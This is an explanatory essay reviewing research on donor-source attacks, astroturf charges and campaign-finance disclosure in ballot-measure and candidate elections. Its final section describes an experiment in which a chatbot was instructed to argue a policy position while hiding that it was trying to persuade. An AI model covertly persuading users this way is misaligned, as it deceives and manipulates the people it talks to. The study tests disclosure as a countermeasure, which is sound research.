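# Do attacks on who funds a campaign sway voters and legislators?

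## What a donor-source attack is and how its effect is measured

In autumn 2022, California governor Gavin Newsom appeared in television ads against Proposition 30, a proposed tax on the state's richest residents that would help pay for electric vehicles. Newsom said supporters were selling the measure as a climate initiative when a single corporation had devised it to steer tax money to itself. The corporation was the ride-hailing company Lyft, which had spent at least $45 million on the yes campaign (Fortune, 2022).

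This kind of argument is called a donor-source attack. It opposes a campaign, group or candidate because of who funds it. It gives voters a reason to doubt the people asking for their vote, without addressing the proposal itself. Newsom would have addressed the proposal if he had said that the tax was too high or the subsidy unnecessary. Opponents of tobacco control, soda taxes, climate policy and AI regulation have all used donor-source attacks. Much of the evidence about their effect comes from ballot measures, which are proposed laws or constitutional changes that citizens vote on directly.

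Such an attack can be true, false or partly both. Newsom's was partly both. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that a coalition of environmental and other advocacy groups had designed the measure, but environmental lawyers had told a newspaper that Lyft was involved in the drafting. Bringing up someone's money is also not always a fallacy. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, note that a scientist's conflict of interest can be relevant to the scientist's claims, and that laypeople who cannot check a claim often have to decide first whom to trust. Voters facing a long ballot are in a similar position. A funding cue is a piece of information about a campaign's money that they use as a shortcut.

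Disclosure means making donors' names or types public, by law or by choice, without necessarily criticising them. A California Teachers Association leaflet against Proposition 30 (2022) contains both an attack and a disclosure. The attack is the phrase "a corporate money grab disguised as a climate initiative", and the disclosure is a separate line naming the leaflet's own main funders, two teachers' organisations. An experiment that shows people a plain list of donors measures the effect of that information alone. An attack adds an interpretation of the information, so the experiment's result cannot simply be taken as the effect of an attack.

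The astroturf charge is a narrower accusation, that a hidden or wealthy sponsor runs and pays for a campaign presented as a citizens' movement. The word comes from a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace it to the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received a pile of letters against a plan to raise alcohol taxes and said that a Texan could tell grass roots from Astroturf. (In the version that Merriam-Webster's *astroturfing* entry quotes, the letters were about insurance.)

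Researchers have not settled on a definition of astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues sort cases by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the supporters are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass, which describes itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass packaging, had real supporters, but a public relations agency working for glass bottle makers ran it. In Amazon's campaign against unionisation, the sponsor was open, but it was doubtful that the tweets supposedly from its employees were really theirs. The dictionary definition requires a concealed organisation that starts and controls the activity, so it would cover Friends of Glass but not Amazon's campaign. Opponents can also make the charge against a group that fits neither definition, such as one with real members and one rich donor whose name is on the public record.

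### What the attack alleges about the donors

Some attacks allege that the donors are hidden. In American politics, political spending by groups that do not reveal their donors is usually called dark money. The accusation can also be that an organisation is a front group, which a sponsor sets up or controls to speak under another name. For example, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* alleged in April 2026 that a political committee tied to OpenAI appeared to be funding an AI-generated news site.

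Other attacks name the donor and allege self-interest, as the attack on Lyft did. That charge had some basis, because California requires ride-hailing companies to move to electric cars by 2030, and a subsidy for those cars would help the company. But as CalMatters' *Where is the campaign money coming from?* pointed out, Proposition 30 set aside no money for Lyft.

Critics can also attack a donor simply for being very rich or for coming from somewhere else. Common Dreams' *California Billionaire Tax Headed for Defeat After $300+ Million Ad Blitz* (2026) blamed spending by the "superrich" for the likely failure of a tax on billionaires. CalMatters' *Why are out-of-state billionaires funding a California voter ID measure?* (2026) raised both points about Richard Uihlein, an Illinois packing-supply magnate who had given $17 million to the measure. The CalMatters piece was a news story, not a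 paid attack, but an opponent could use its headline in an ad.

The allegations call for different replies, so a study of one is weak evidence about another. A group accused of hiding its donors can publish their names, and a company accused of self-interest can point to what the measure would and would not pay it. Publishing names doesn't help a campaign whose donor is a well-known billionaire, and it probably makes matters worse for one whose donors all live in another state. Local volunteers and endorsements might help the campaign with out-of-state donors.

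### The steps and the arithmetic

An attack loses a campaign votes only if several things happen in turn. People have to hear it, find it at least plausible, and think worse of the messenger as a result. That lower opinion then has to change how they vote, and it may well not, since a voter can dislike Lyft and still want cheaper electric cars. Finally, the campaign's reply has to fail to win them back. Denny Zane, an early organiser of Proposition 30, gave the reply "Activists started this" in Bloomberg Government's *Lyft Escalates Political Fight Over Proposed Climate Tax*.

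An attack affects fewer people at each step from belief to vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 voters hear an attack, 60 believe it, 30 of those think worse of the campaign, and five of the 30 change their vote. A study that measures only belief, or only the group's reputation, will make the attack look far more damaging than it was in the actual vote.

For the electorate as a whole the loss is:

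**points lost = (share of voters reached × average change among those reached) − points the reply recovers**

In another example with invented numbers, the attack reaches 40% of voters and lowers support among them by 5 percentage points, which is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points across the electorate. A reply recovers half a point, leaving a net loss of 1.5 points. A measure that stood at 51% would lose, while one at 58% would still pass comfortably.

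The average change is a net figure, so people who move toward the campaign because the attack annoyed them reduce it. It also has to be the change that remains on election day, because persuasion fades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a video and a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition. Both raised support by about 13 points immediately afterwards, and about 5 points of that remained some five weeks later. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found signs that the effect of one short article or clip can last up to a week. It also concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect the cumulative effect of repeated exposure to partisan media. This leaves a gap in the evidence on donor-source attacks, since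 campaigns run the same attack for weeks.

Reach probably matters more than wording. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If that is right, a clumsy attack with a large advertising budget should do more harm than a clever one that only political reporters read.

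Researchers often run the formula backwards, dividing an observed shift by the share of people reached. The standard version, the persuasion rate, also divides by the share who were not already on the persuader's side. In the invented example, if 45% of voters opposed the measure to begin with, the other 55% could be persuaded to oppose it. The 2-point shift before the reply then gives a rate of 2 ÷ 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 9% of the supporters who heard the attack. The result depends heavily on the guess about reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame that uses the same formula for donations, reports two rates from the same data: 0.94% assuming the rhetoric could have reached everyone, and about 9.45% assuming it reached a tenth of them.

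Studies report effects as changes in either vote share or margin, which are easy to confuse. If 1.5% of voters switch from yes to no, the yes share falls by 1.5 points, the no share rises by 1.5, and the margin between them changes by 3.

### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers show different information to randomly chosen groups of respondents and compare their answers. Since chance alone decides who sees what, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the information. Barnes and colleagues used this method to study an attack similar to the donor-source attack. They gave 439 college students a series of scientific claims, some alone and some followed by a criticism, and asked for their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The criticism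 might be that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. Criticism of the evidence lowered attitudes by 0.63 points on average and the conflict of interest lowered them by 0.59, but the gap between these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. Calling the scientist sloppy, or criticising the university that awarded the scientist's degree, made almost no difference.

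An attack on someone's funding can do as much damage as an attack on their evidence, at least under these conditions, which favored the attack. The researchers chose invented or unfamiliar claims so that nobody would have a firm view beforehand, nobody replied on the scientist's behalf, and everyone read the criticism because it was on the page. This kind of survey experiment measures the middle steps, from believing the attack to changing an opinion, but not how many people an attack would reach. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) notes that experiments have excellent internal validity, meaning that their conclusions hold for the people in the study, but that those conclusions may not hold for a larger population.

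One guide to how much to discount a survey result comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how their own result would carry over to YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was that the real effect would be about 14% of the survey effect, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. If the 5 points in the invented example had come from a survey experiment, the median guess would reduce them to 0.7 points among the people reached and 0.28 points across the electorate, before any reply. The lowest guess would give 0.02 points across the electorate and the highest 1.2. These guesses are opinions about one kind of ad, and their spread is at least as informative as their median.

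A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random. A respondent might compare several pairs of ballot measures that differ in cost, party endorsement and largest donor. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices, and so whether a funding cue still matters when people also see party and policy. The weakness is that the profiles show the donor as prominently as the party, which real campaigns seldom do. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that the design can inflate effects, and that their direction and relative importance can differ from real life, but it does not claim that this must happen in every conjoint study.

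An experiment's result also depends on what the comparison group saw. If one group watches an attack ad and the other watches nothing, the result reflects the whole ad, including the music, the governor and the complaint about taxes. To isolate the effect of the donor attack, the second group has to watch the same ad without the line about the money.

Field experiments randomise real campaigning. In 2008 a political committee called Defend Oregon planned to mail voting guides on twelve state ballot measures to most households in Oregon. Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, randomly assigned 500 voting precincts to get the guides and 200 to go without, then compared the official returns. On ten of the twelve measures, the guides moved the margin in the intended direction by 2.5 to 6 points. Turnout did not change,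 so people most likely switched sides, which would make the shift 1.25 to 3 points of vote share. The researchers estimated that two measures that narrowly failed would have passed without the mail. The guides gave voting recommendations and were not donor-source attacks, so the results show only that a cheap message can move votes on ballot measures. Defend Oregon would have been a good target for a donor-source attack, since seven donors had supplied 80% of its budget.

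Results like these average over everyone in the chosen precincts, including people who threw the guide away. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that researchers can't simply compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, because the two groups are likely to differ in other ways. It is safer to compare the groups as randomised and, where the design allows, divide the difference between them by the share of people the treatment reached.

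The effect also depends on the kind of election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments, added nine of their own, and estimated the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections at zero. But they found effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. Such experiments don't measure the effect of the rival campaign's reply. The rival doesn't know which voters are in which group, so its reply reaches both and drops out of the comparison. A field experiment can therefore estimate the first part of the formula, reach times change, but not the half point that the reply wins back. A survey experiment can test a reply if the researcher adds a group that sees one, but only on people who have no choice about hearing it.

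Tracking polls repeat the same question every week, so they measure the combined effect of the attack, the reply and everything else that happened in the meantime. If support falls in the week an attack begins, the cause might be the attack, a newspaper endorsement or ordinary shifts among undecided voters. Sampling error is also large compared with the effects being measured. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points through chance alone, and each would need roughly 8,500 respondents to distinguish a fall of 1.5 points from chance.

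Election results count actual votes and reflect every step from attack to vote, but they can't show how the same California campaign would have gone without the attack. Comparing many past elections is of limited help because opponents choose where to attack, and they may go after donors most often in contests that were already close or against campaigns that were already weak. Rogers and Middleton recount that research on campaign spending, which faces a similar problem, has produced three incompatible answers: spending on ballot measures has no effect, it works only for the no side, and it works for both sides. A single result is even harder to interpret. The billionaires' side was winning when Common Dreams published its complaint about their money, but criticism of the donors could have taken five points from that side or none.

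## Whether voters learn who funds a campaign

A few voters learn who funds a campaign from public records or a newspaper. The rest find out only if someone tells them.

### Why a donor's name could be useful

Ballot measures carry no party label, so voters have less to go by. The law professor Michael Kang (2003) argues that this shortage of shortcuts, more than ignorance or heavy spending, explains why voters get confused about ballot measures. A donor's name could serve as a shortcut. A voter who distrusts insurers and knows they are paying for a measure on insurance prices can decide how to vote without reading it.

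The size of the donation might also help voters. A group is unlikely to spend millions on a trivial change, so voters can take heavy spending by the yes side as a sign that the measure would change a lot. Voters who are content with the status quo then have a reason to vote no.

The best-known evidence comes from California in 1988, when voters faced five competing measures on car insurance. The insurance industry, trial lawyers and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader all had favourites, while the parties mostly stayed out. The campaigns spent over $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll in a single city to test whether a shortcut could replace detailed knowledge. The poll asked which of the measures would do each of four things, such as give discounts to good drivers or limit lawyers' fees. Voters who scored at least ten out of 20 counted as well informed.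 Lupia also recorded whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure.

Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who knew it, with a gap of less than 2.5 percentage points on every measure. Among poorly informed voters who didn't know the position, the gap ranged from 8 to 49 points and was largest on Proposition 103, Nader's measure.

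Lenient scoring made the result look clearer than it was. A blank counted as a correct "no", so a person who skipped every question would have scored 13 and been classed as well informed. About half of people guessing at random would also have qualified. Under stricter scoring, which adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong one, the gap for poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points. For those who didn't know it, the gap is 11 to 36 points. The pattern remains, but an exit poll can't show that the shortcut caused it, because people who knew what the insurers wanted had probably followed the campaign more closely in other ways.

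Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins (2010), in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, give a reason to doubt that the shortcut helps voters much. They polled 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and later they asked how people had voted. About 26% had voted against their own stated preference. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure were no more likely to vote in line with their preference than voters who knew nothing about it. Lupia compared voters with better-informed voters, while Burnett and colleagues compared them with their own preferences. I expect the second is the harder test.

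Neither study is about donations specifically. Lupia's voters needed to know only which side the insurers were on, and they could learn that without campaign finance records. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, identified each insurance proposal by its sponsor when it reported its poll on the 1988 measures. Nader's proposal led 50% to 34%, and the industry's no-fault plan trailed 28% to 55%.

### What people read when they have a choice

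Primo (2013), in *Information at the Margin*, asked what disclosure adds to everything else a voter can find out. In October 2010, 1,066 registered voters in Florida read the text of an invented ballot measure, which would have ended a state tax benefit for businesses that knowingly employ unauthorised immigrants. Primo randomly divided them into three groups:

- Group A voted on the measure straight away.
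- Group B could first open any of ten newspaper articles, a voter guide and two campaign ads.
- Group C had the same choice plus two articles that reported donations.

Everyone then tried to say which side each of 13 interest groups was on. Five of the groups appeared only in the two articles about donations.

Nearly 40% of the people in groups B and C opened nothing. About 32% opened the voter guide, and slightly over a quarter opened each ad. The two articles about donations were opened least, at 6.9% and 7.7%. About 10.5% of group C, or some 36 people, opened at least one of them. Those readers opened 7.75 items on average, compared with 1.72 for the rest of the group.

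People in group C correctly identified an average of 5.7 interest groups, compared with 4.8 in groups A and B. Primo attributes this lead to other reading rather than to disclosure. People in group C who read only the voter guide identified 2.58 more interest groups than group A, and those who also read an article about donations identified 2.62 more. Chance probably explains part of the lead too, because group C beat group B by about 0.9 even among people who opened nothing and so couldn't have learned from the articles.

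The evidence that the articles taught people nothing is weaker than the evidence that few people read them. Only about 11 people read an article about donations without also reading the guide. They beat group A by 0.69 interest groups, but the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of nearly two to a gain of about three. People also chose what to read rather than being randomly assigned, which could bias the comparison, although Primo expects that bias to make disclosure look more effective than it is.

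The Institute for Justice, a group that litigates against disclosure laws, funded the survey, and Primo presented the results as an expert witness in campaign finance cases in Florida and Mississippi. In a later report, the Institute for Justice (2015) used the experiment to argue that disclosure does little for voters and burdens people who want to take part in politics. The funding is a good reason to check the design, but the design made participants more likely to read about donations than voters in a typical campaign. One article in six mentioned donations, far more than in a typical campaign, and all the articles were one click away.

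Supporters of disclosure have a better objection, that Primo measured the wrong thing. The experiment tested whether people could match interest groups to sides, not whether they trusted a campaign less or voted differently after learning who paid for it. Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, argues that information about money also shows voters what kind of person a candidate is, and cites experiments in which people chose different candidates after learning about dark money support. With a ballot measure, voters can judge the character of its backers instead.

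Whether voters learn who funds a campaign matters legally because American courts have upheld disclosure rules largely to keep voters informed, as *Disclosure's Last Stand?* recounts. The other usual justification is preventing corruption, but according to Wood, the Supreme Court does not accept it for ballot measures, where there is no candidate to corrupt.

Disclosure could also help people who never read about it. Primo points out that interest groups have a reason to publicise their opponents' positions as well as their own. Much of that information would circulate without any disclosure law, but the exceptions matter most for donor-source attacks. A company that openly campaigns for a measure reveals its own support, but if it pays through a committee with an innocuous name, an opponent may need the public record to attack it as the funder.

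### Which voters can use the information

In a survey experiment reported in *Following the Money?*, Boudreau and MacKenzie (2021) asked people for their opinions on initiatives in a real election. Respondents saw information about donors, the parties' positions, policy information from a nonpartisan expert, or nothing extra. Because the researchers showed people the donor information directly, the results did not depend on whether they would have read it on their own. Overall, donor information influenced opinions about as much as the party and expert information did.

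The effect appeared only among people who already knew a fair amount about politics. It was negligible among uninformed citizens because they struggled to work out what a donor wanted from the policy and how that related to their own interests.

This seems to contradict Lupia's study, in which poorly informed voters apparently gained the most from a shortcut. The results may differ because Lupia's shortcut required less reasoning. In 1988 voters only had to know that insurers opposed a measure on insurance prices, and an insurer's interest in prices is obvious. A typical list of donors includes unions, investors and committees whose interest in the measure is much harder to guess.

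An attack ad explains what a donor's support implies, as Newsom's did about Lyft, so it might sway uninformed voters who wouldn't respond to a plain list of donors. But Boudreau and MacKenzie didn't test attacks, and these voters might also ignore or forget the ad.

### How the name reaches people who aren't looking

News coverage is the easiest way for voters to learn who funds a campaign. A CalMatters article on the out-of-state donors behind California's voter ID measure also ran on the websites of LAist and the Mountain View Voice the same day. Reporters do work that hardly any voter would do. Uzcategui-Litggett and Li (2026), in *How we classified nearly $900 million in contributions from individuals, companies and PACs*, describe how CalMatters sorted the money behind that year's campaigns. But such coverage is rare in ordinary years. Primo cites a study of 194 American newspapers between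 2002 and 2004, which found that each ran an average of about three stories a year on the financing of candidate campaigns. Fewer than a fifth of those stories were analysis that might tell readers about the donors.

Opponents' ads reach more people, including those who skip political news. But in California, an attack on one donor has to compete with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of other messages. Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America Combined*, reports that ballot measure campaigns nationwide raised $1.2 billion for 2026, over two-thirds of it in California.

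A campaign's own ads can also name its funders. Under a 2017 California law, AB 249, ballot measure ads must show their three largest funders in large, clear type on a black background. According to the California Clean Money Campaign, which sponsored the law, its tracing rules require ads to name the original funders even when the money has passed through several layers of organisations. Everyone who watches the ad can see these names. Committees that raise $1 million or more must also list their top ten contributors on a state website, but only people who look there will see the list.

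Another law, AB 1416, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2022, puts names on the ballot itself. The ballot text for each statewide measure now ends with lists of supporters and opponents, each up to 125 characters long, and local governments may do the same for local measures. The names come from the signers of the official arguments in the voter guide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' analysis of *AB 1416* (2022). The lists reach everyone who reads the ballot, but they don't disclose donors. A teachers' union or taxpayers' association that gave nothing can appear, and a company that paid for the campaign can be left off if it didn't sign an argument.

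There appears to be no published study of how AB 1416 has affected actual votes. The closest evidence is two online polls that its sponsor ran in 2019 for an earlier version of the bill, reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for SB 636, the Ballot DISCLOSE Act* (2020). One poll showed 661 likely voters five past propositions as they appeared on the ballot. The other showed 622 different people the same propositions with the lists added. When organisations that a respondent trusted supported a measure and none opposed it, the lists raised the yes vote by 9%. They lowered the no vote by the same amount when the trusted organisations were all on the other side.

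I would treat that 9% as a high estimate. The sponsor wanted the bill to pass, the two samples were matched on demographics instead of randomly assigned, and the figure covers only the cases in which trusted groups were all on one side. Respondents also hadn't just been through a campaign in which they might have learned the same thing. Researchers might get a better test from local measures by comparing places that print the lists with places that don't.

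In the first poll, 79% of respondents said it was important to know who supports and opposes a measure, but only 21% were very confident that they knew this when they voted.

### How much of the electorate an attack can reach

An attacker with no money for advertising depends on news coverage and on people sharing the story. Primo's 10.5% is a reasonable upper limit for a single story of this kind, because few real voters are asked about a measure while the article is one click away. A scandal that leads the news for a week could exceed that figure.

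Paid advertising works differently, and a simple model shows how reach grows with the budget. Suppose a campaign buys an average of *n* exposures per voter, scattered at random, and each exposure has a probability *p* of being noticed. Then:

**share of voters reached = 1 − e^(−n × p)**

Primo's respondents opened the voter guide about a third of the time, so one third is a rough starting guess for *p*. However, choosing to open a document is different from noticing a television ad.

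| Average exposures per voter | Share who notice at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 90% |

The first exposure per voter reaches 28% of the electorate. Going from three exposures per voter to seven adds 27 points and costs four times as much as the first, if the price per exposure stays the same. Returns probably fall faster in real campaigns, because people who watch a lot of television see the same ad many times while others never see it.

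The first row corresponds roughly to one mailing to every household, which a well-funded committee such as Defend Oregon could afford. Reaching the lower rows would take something like a sustained statewide television campaign.

Voters who notice an attack may also forget it by the time they vote. The two sides spent almost $40 million on Proposition 7, yet a strong majority of the San Diego voters couldn't answer more than one of three basic questions about it. One of the questions was which side the gas and electric companies were on. Voters have more to learn when the donors are unfamiliar. AI interests fund super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Few people recognise these super PACs, so an ad would have to introduce them before attacking them.

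I estimate that an attack with no budget reaches under a tenth of voters and one with a single statewide mailing reaches about a quarter. With weeks of heavy television, perhaps half of voters hear the attack and still remember it when they vote. If the attack lowers support by 5 points among the people it reaches, as in the invented example earlier, support across the electorate would fall by under 0.5 points, about 1.25 points and 2.5 points respectively, before any reply.

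Buying ads to spread the attack also exposes the attacker's funders. In California, an ad that attacks the other side's donors has to show its own three largest funders on the screen.

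## How naming the donors changes the effect of a political ad

A political ad tends to persuade more people when it comes from a group they have never heard of. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, cite an American experiment from 2012 in which ads from unknown interest groups worked better than ads from a candidate or a well-known group. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, reports that people in the same experiment who liked the National Rifle Association were as easily persuaded by an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America, as by the NRA itself.

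Naming the donors could take this advantage away.

### Why an unfamiliar name helps

Voters who dislike a party or an oil company have a reason to ignore its ads, but an unfamiliar group name, such as Citizens for a Safer America, has no bad associations to put them off.

Campaigns also pick names that sound trustworthy. In 2010 the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) gave $46.4 million of the $46.5 million raised in support of California's Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to set up their own electricity services. The company created and paid for a group called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote (Lesenyie 2020, *Reading the Fine Print*).

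People readily credit groups with such names with expertise. For the 2024 study, Lesenyie asked 160 people to rate various groups' expertise on a five-point scale. On electricity, the campaign committee Stop the PG&E Powergrab scored 3.6 and the Sierra Club, one of the country's best-known environmental organisations, scored 2.8. The averages leave out everyone who answered "don't know".

Attack ads on candidates have a further advantage when a group runs them, because voters often punish a candidate for going negative but can't vote against a group. In *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments with a negative ad that was identical except for its sponsor. Candidates benefited from leaving the attack to their party, and more from leaving it to an independent group. This part of the advantage shouldn't carry over to ballot measures, which have no candidate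 to punish.

Election results are consistent with an advantage for anonymous groups, but they don't prove it. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of state races in 2014. Nonprofits that kept their donors secret supported the winner or attacked the loser in 63% of the races they spent on, while independent groups as a whole were on the winning side in just under half. The nonprofits may have chosen easier races.

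### What a list of donors does to an attack ad

Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky ran an early test of disclosure in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013). They showed 1,213 people a real attack ad by the super PAC American Crossroads against Robin Carnahan, the Democratic candidate in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. Some participants then saw a list of the group's top five donors and how much each had given. Others read a news article that either named the top donors or described how the group kept its donors secret.

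Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) reports that the list made the ad less effective, the article naming the donors had no apparent effect, and the article about secrecy weakened the ad most. Dowling and Wichowsky suggest that voters pay more attention to financial information when it is presented directly, as on a nutrition label. That may be right, because a reader can easily skim past names in an article. But their abstract reports only "some evidence" that the format matters, so this explanation is less certain than the main finding that disclosure helped the attacked candidate.

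In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people an invented ad and varied whether its sponsor was a candidate or an unknown group, whether the group's donors were large or small, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or from a disclaimer in the ad. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's when the donors were not disclosed, and equally effective when they were.

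Dowling and colleagues tested the wording of the disclaimer. In March 2016 they recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone watched a professionally made ad attacking Mike Erickson, an invented state senator whose challenger was James Cook. The researchers used seven versions of the ad and reported results for five, which ended as follows:

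- no statement of who had paid for the ad
- a standard disclaimer naming an invented group, USA Forward
- the same disclaimer, with a clause admitting that the group does not disclose its donors
- a disclaimer listing four top donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each
- a statement that Cook had paid for and approved the ad

All five ads hurt Erickson badly. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of respondents said they would vote for him. His rating fell least when Cook was the sponsor. It also fell less when the ad listed donors, but the researchers couldn't distinguish that drop from the one for the ad with no disclaimer.

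More people said they would vote for Erickson when the ad listed donors or came from Cook than when it carried a disclaimer that its donors were secret. But neither the ad that listed donors nor the one from Cook differed significantly in its effect from the ad that named only USA Forward.

The paper concludes that listing top donors may be an effective reform. Its evidence for this is fairly weak, because chance could explain the difference between naming the group and naming its donors, which is the most relevant comparison. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 290 people saw each version of the ad. With support near 16%, two groups of that size can differ by about six points by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

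The donor list didn't clearly damage USA Forward's reputation either. People who saw the list gave the group its lowest ratings, but these were not significantly lower than the ratings from people who saw only its name.

In both experiments that included a candidate's ad, naming the donors reduced the effect of the group's ad to roughly that of the candidate's, and neither experiment found a larger drop. This may be because viewers already know that a candidate's ad is self-interested, and mostly learn from a list of donors that the group's ad is too.

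### Whether small donors help and secrecy hurts

Ridout and colleagues found that once viewers knew about the donors, ads from small-donor groups were no more effective than ads from large-donor groups. This is a single experiment and could have missed a modest advantage. It also didn't include an opponent accusing the group of serving billionaires, which is when having many small donors would be most useful.

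The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In the 2013 experiment, learning that the donors were secret reduced the ad's effectiveness more than learning who they were. In the 2016 experiment, however, the ad that stated its donors were secret was more effective than the one that listed rich donors.

Participants in the 2013 experiment read a whole article about donor secrecy, while those in the 2016 experiment heard one clause about it in a disclaimer. The clause was based on a proposal by the Yale law professor Heather Gerken to make dark money groups admit that they hide their donors. Dowling and colleagues suggest that it may have been too subtle for the average voter.

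If so, secrecy does a group little harm until someone makes an issue of it, as an opponent does by alleging dark money. A group with unpopular donors then has to guess whether an attack is coming. It is probably better off staying quiet if nobody is likely to mention its funding, but if an attack is certain, the 2013 result suggests publishing the names first. That result comes from one ad by one group.

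### Ads about ballot measures

The best evidence on ballot measures comes from Lesenyie's 2020 study. Lesenyie first measured how knowledgeable and trustworthy people found real campaign names and the interest groups behind them, then varied the disclosure in six ads about ballot initiatives. Some viewers saw no disclosure, some saw only the campaign's name (a "veiled" disclosure), and some learned who the major donor was.

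People's reactions mostly depended on how credible they found the donor. When they learned that a donor they didn't find credible was behind the ad, they turned against its argument. A veiled disclosure made such donors' arguments more persuasive. For three of the six ads, support was the same whether viewers saw the campaign's name or no disclosure. Two of the ads may also have already persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded.

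This is worse for the donor than the results for candidate ads, where disclosure only removed the advantage of being unknown. On a ballot measure, naming an unpopular donor can apparently make an ad reduce support for the donor's side.

Viewers also have to notice the name. *Reading the Fine Print?* (Lesenyie, 2016) reports that people were no better at recalling the sponsor when the disclosure came in the first five seconds of an ad than in the last five.

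The 2024 study tested whether naming a trusted donor helps a campaign. In it, 327 students, most of them liberal, watched real ads about three California measures. Some versions included a disclosure naming a donor that similar students trusted: the Sierra Club, the Nature Conservancy or Whole Foods. Some students first read a newspaper editorial that argued for the opposite side.

Naming the donor made no significant difference among students who hadn't read an editorial. For example, 24% supported Proposition 16 after seeing an opposition ad that named no donor, and 25% supported it after seeing the same ad with the Sierra Club named as the donor.

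The editorial raised support for Proposition 16 to 51% among students who saw the ad without a donor, but support was 33% among those who saw the Sierra Club's name. Naming the club therefore recovered 18 of the 27 points the ad's side had lost. On the other two measures, naming the trusted donor recovered nothing. At most about 80 students saw each combination of ad and editorial, and groups of that size can differ by about 15 points through chance. The results are therefore weak evidence either way on whether naming a popular donor helps.

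The editorials had a more consistent effect than the donors' names. They moved opinion away from the ad by 27, 14 and 6 points, although only the 27-point shift was significant at the 5% level.

### Tests of disclosure online

Stafford and colleagues tested anonymity with real Facebook ads about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. They edited each ad so that it appeared to come from Labour, the Conservatives or a little-known campaign group. In July 2019, they asked 201 supporters of the two parties to rate the ads on seven-point scales. Supporters trusted an ad about one point more when it appeared to come from their own party than from the other. Trust in ads from the little-known groups fell in between. The researchers then registered their predictions and repeated the study with 404 people. They found a similar pattern with smaller differences.

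The shipbuilding ad shows that a campaign can gain trust by hiding its source. Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to Labour through the trade union Unite, originally placed the ad. In the first experiment, Conservative supporters trusted it as much under the group's name as under their own party's, and more than under Labour's.

This suggests that disclosure does most damage among people who already dislike the source.

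The effect of party names depended on how loyal people were to their party. Unlike the effect of donor information in Boudreau and MacKenzie's experiment, it did not depend on how much they knew about politics, perhaps because a party's name needs no explanation.

A later experiment tested imprints, the small print that British law now requires on online political ads to identify who is behind them. The 1,108 party supporters did not rate ads with their own party's imprint significantly higher than ads with the other party's. They found an ad slightly more trustworthy and interesting with a neutral group's imprint than with the opposing party's. An imprint names the source once, in small type, while the ads in the first experiment named it in three places. California's large-type disclosures on ballot measure ads should therefore have more effect than a British imprint.

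Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure of a campaign's intentions rather than its donors. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI system that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

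| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably made no difference because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to one. Naming a donor may be just as ineffective when voters already assume the donor is involved. Few people would be surprised to learn that tobacco companies had paid for a campaign against a tobacco tax.

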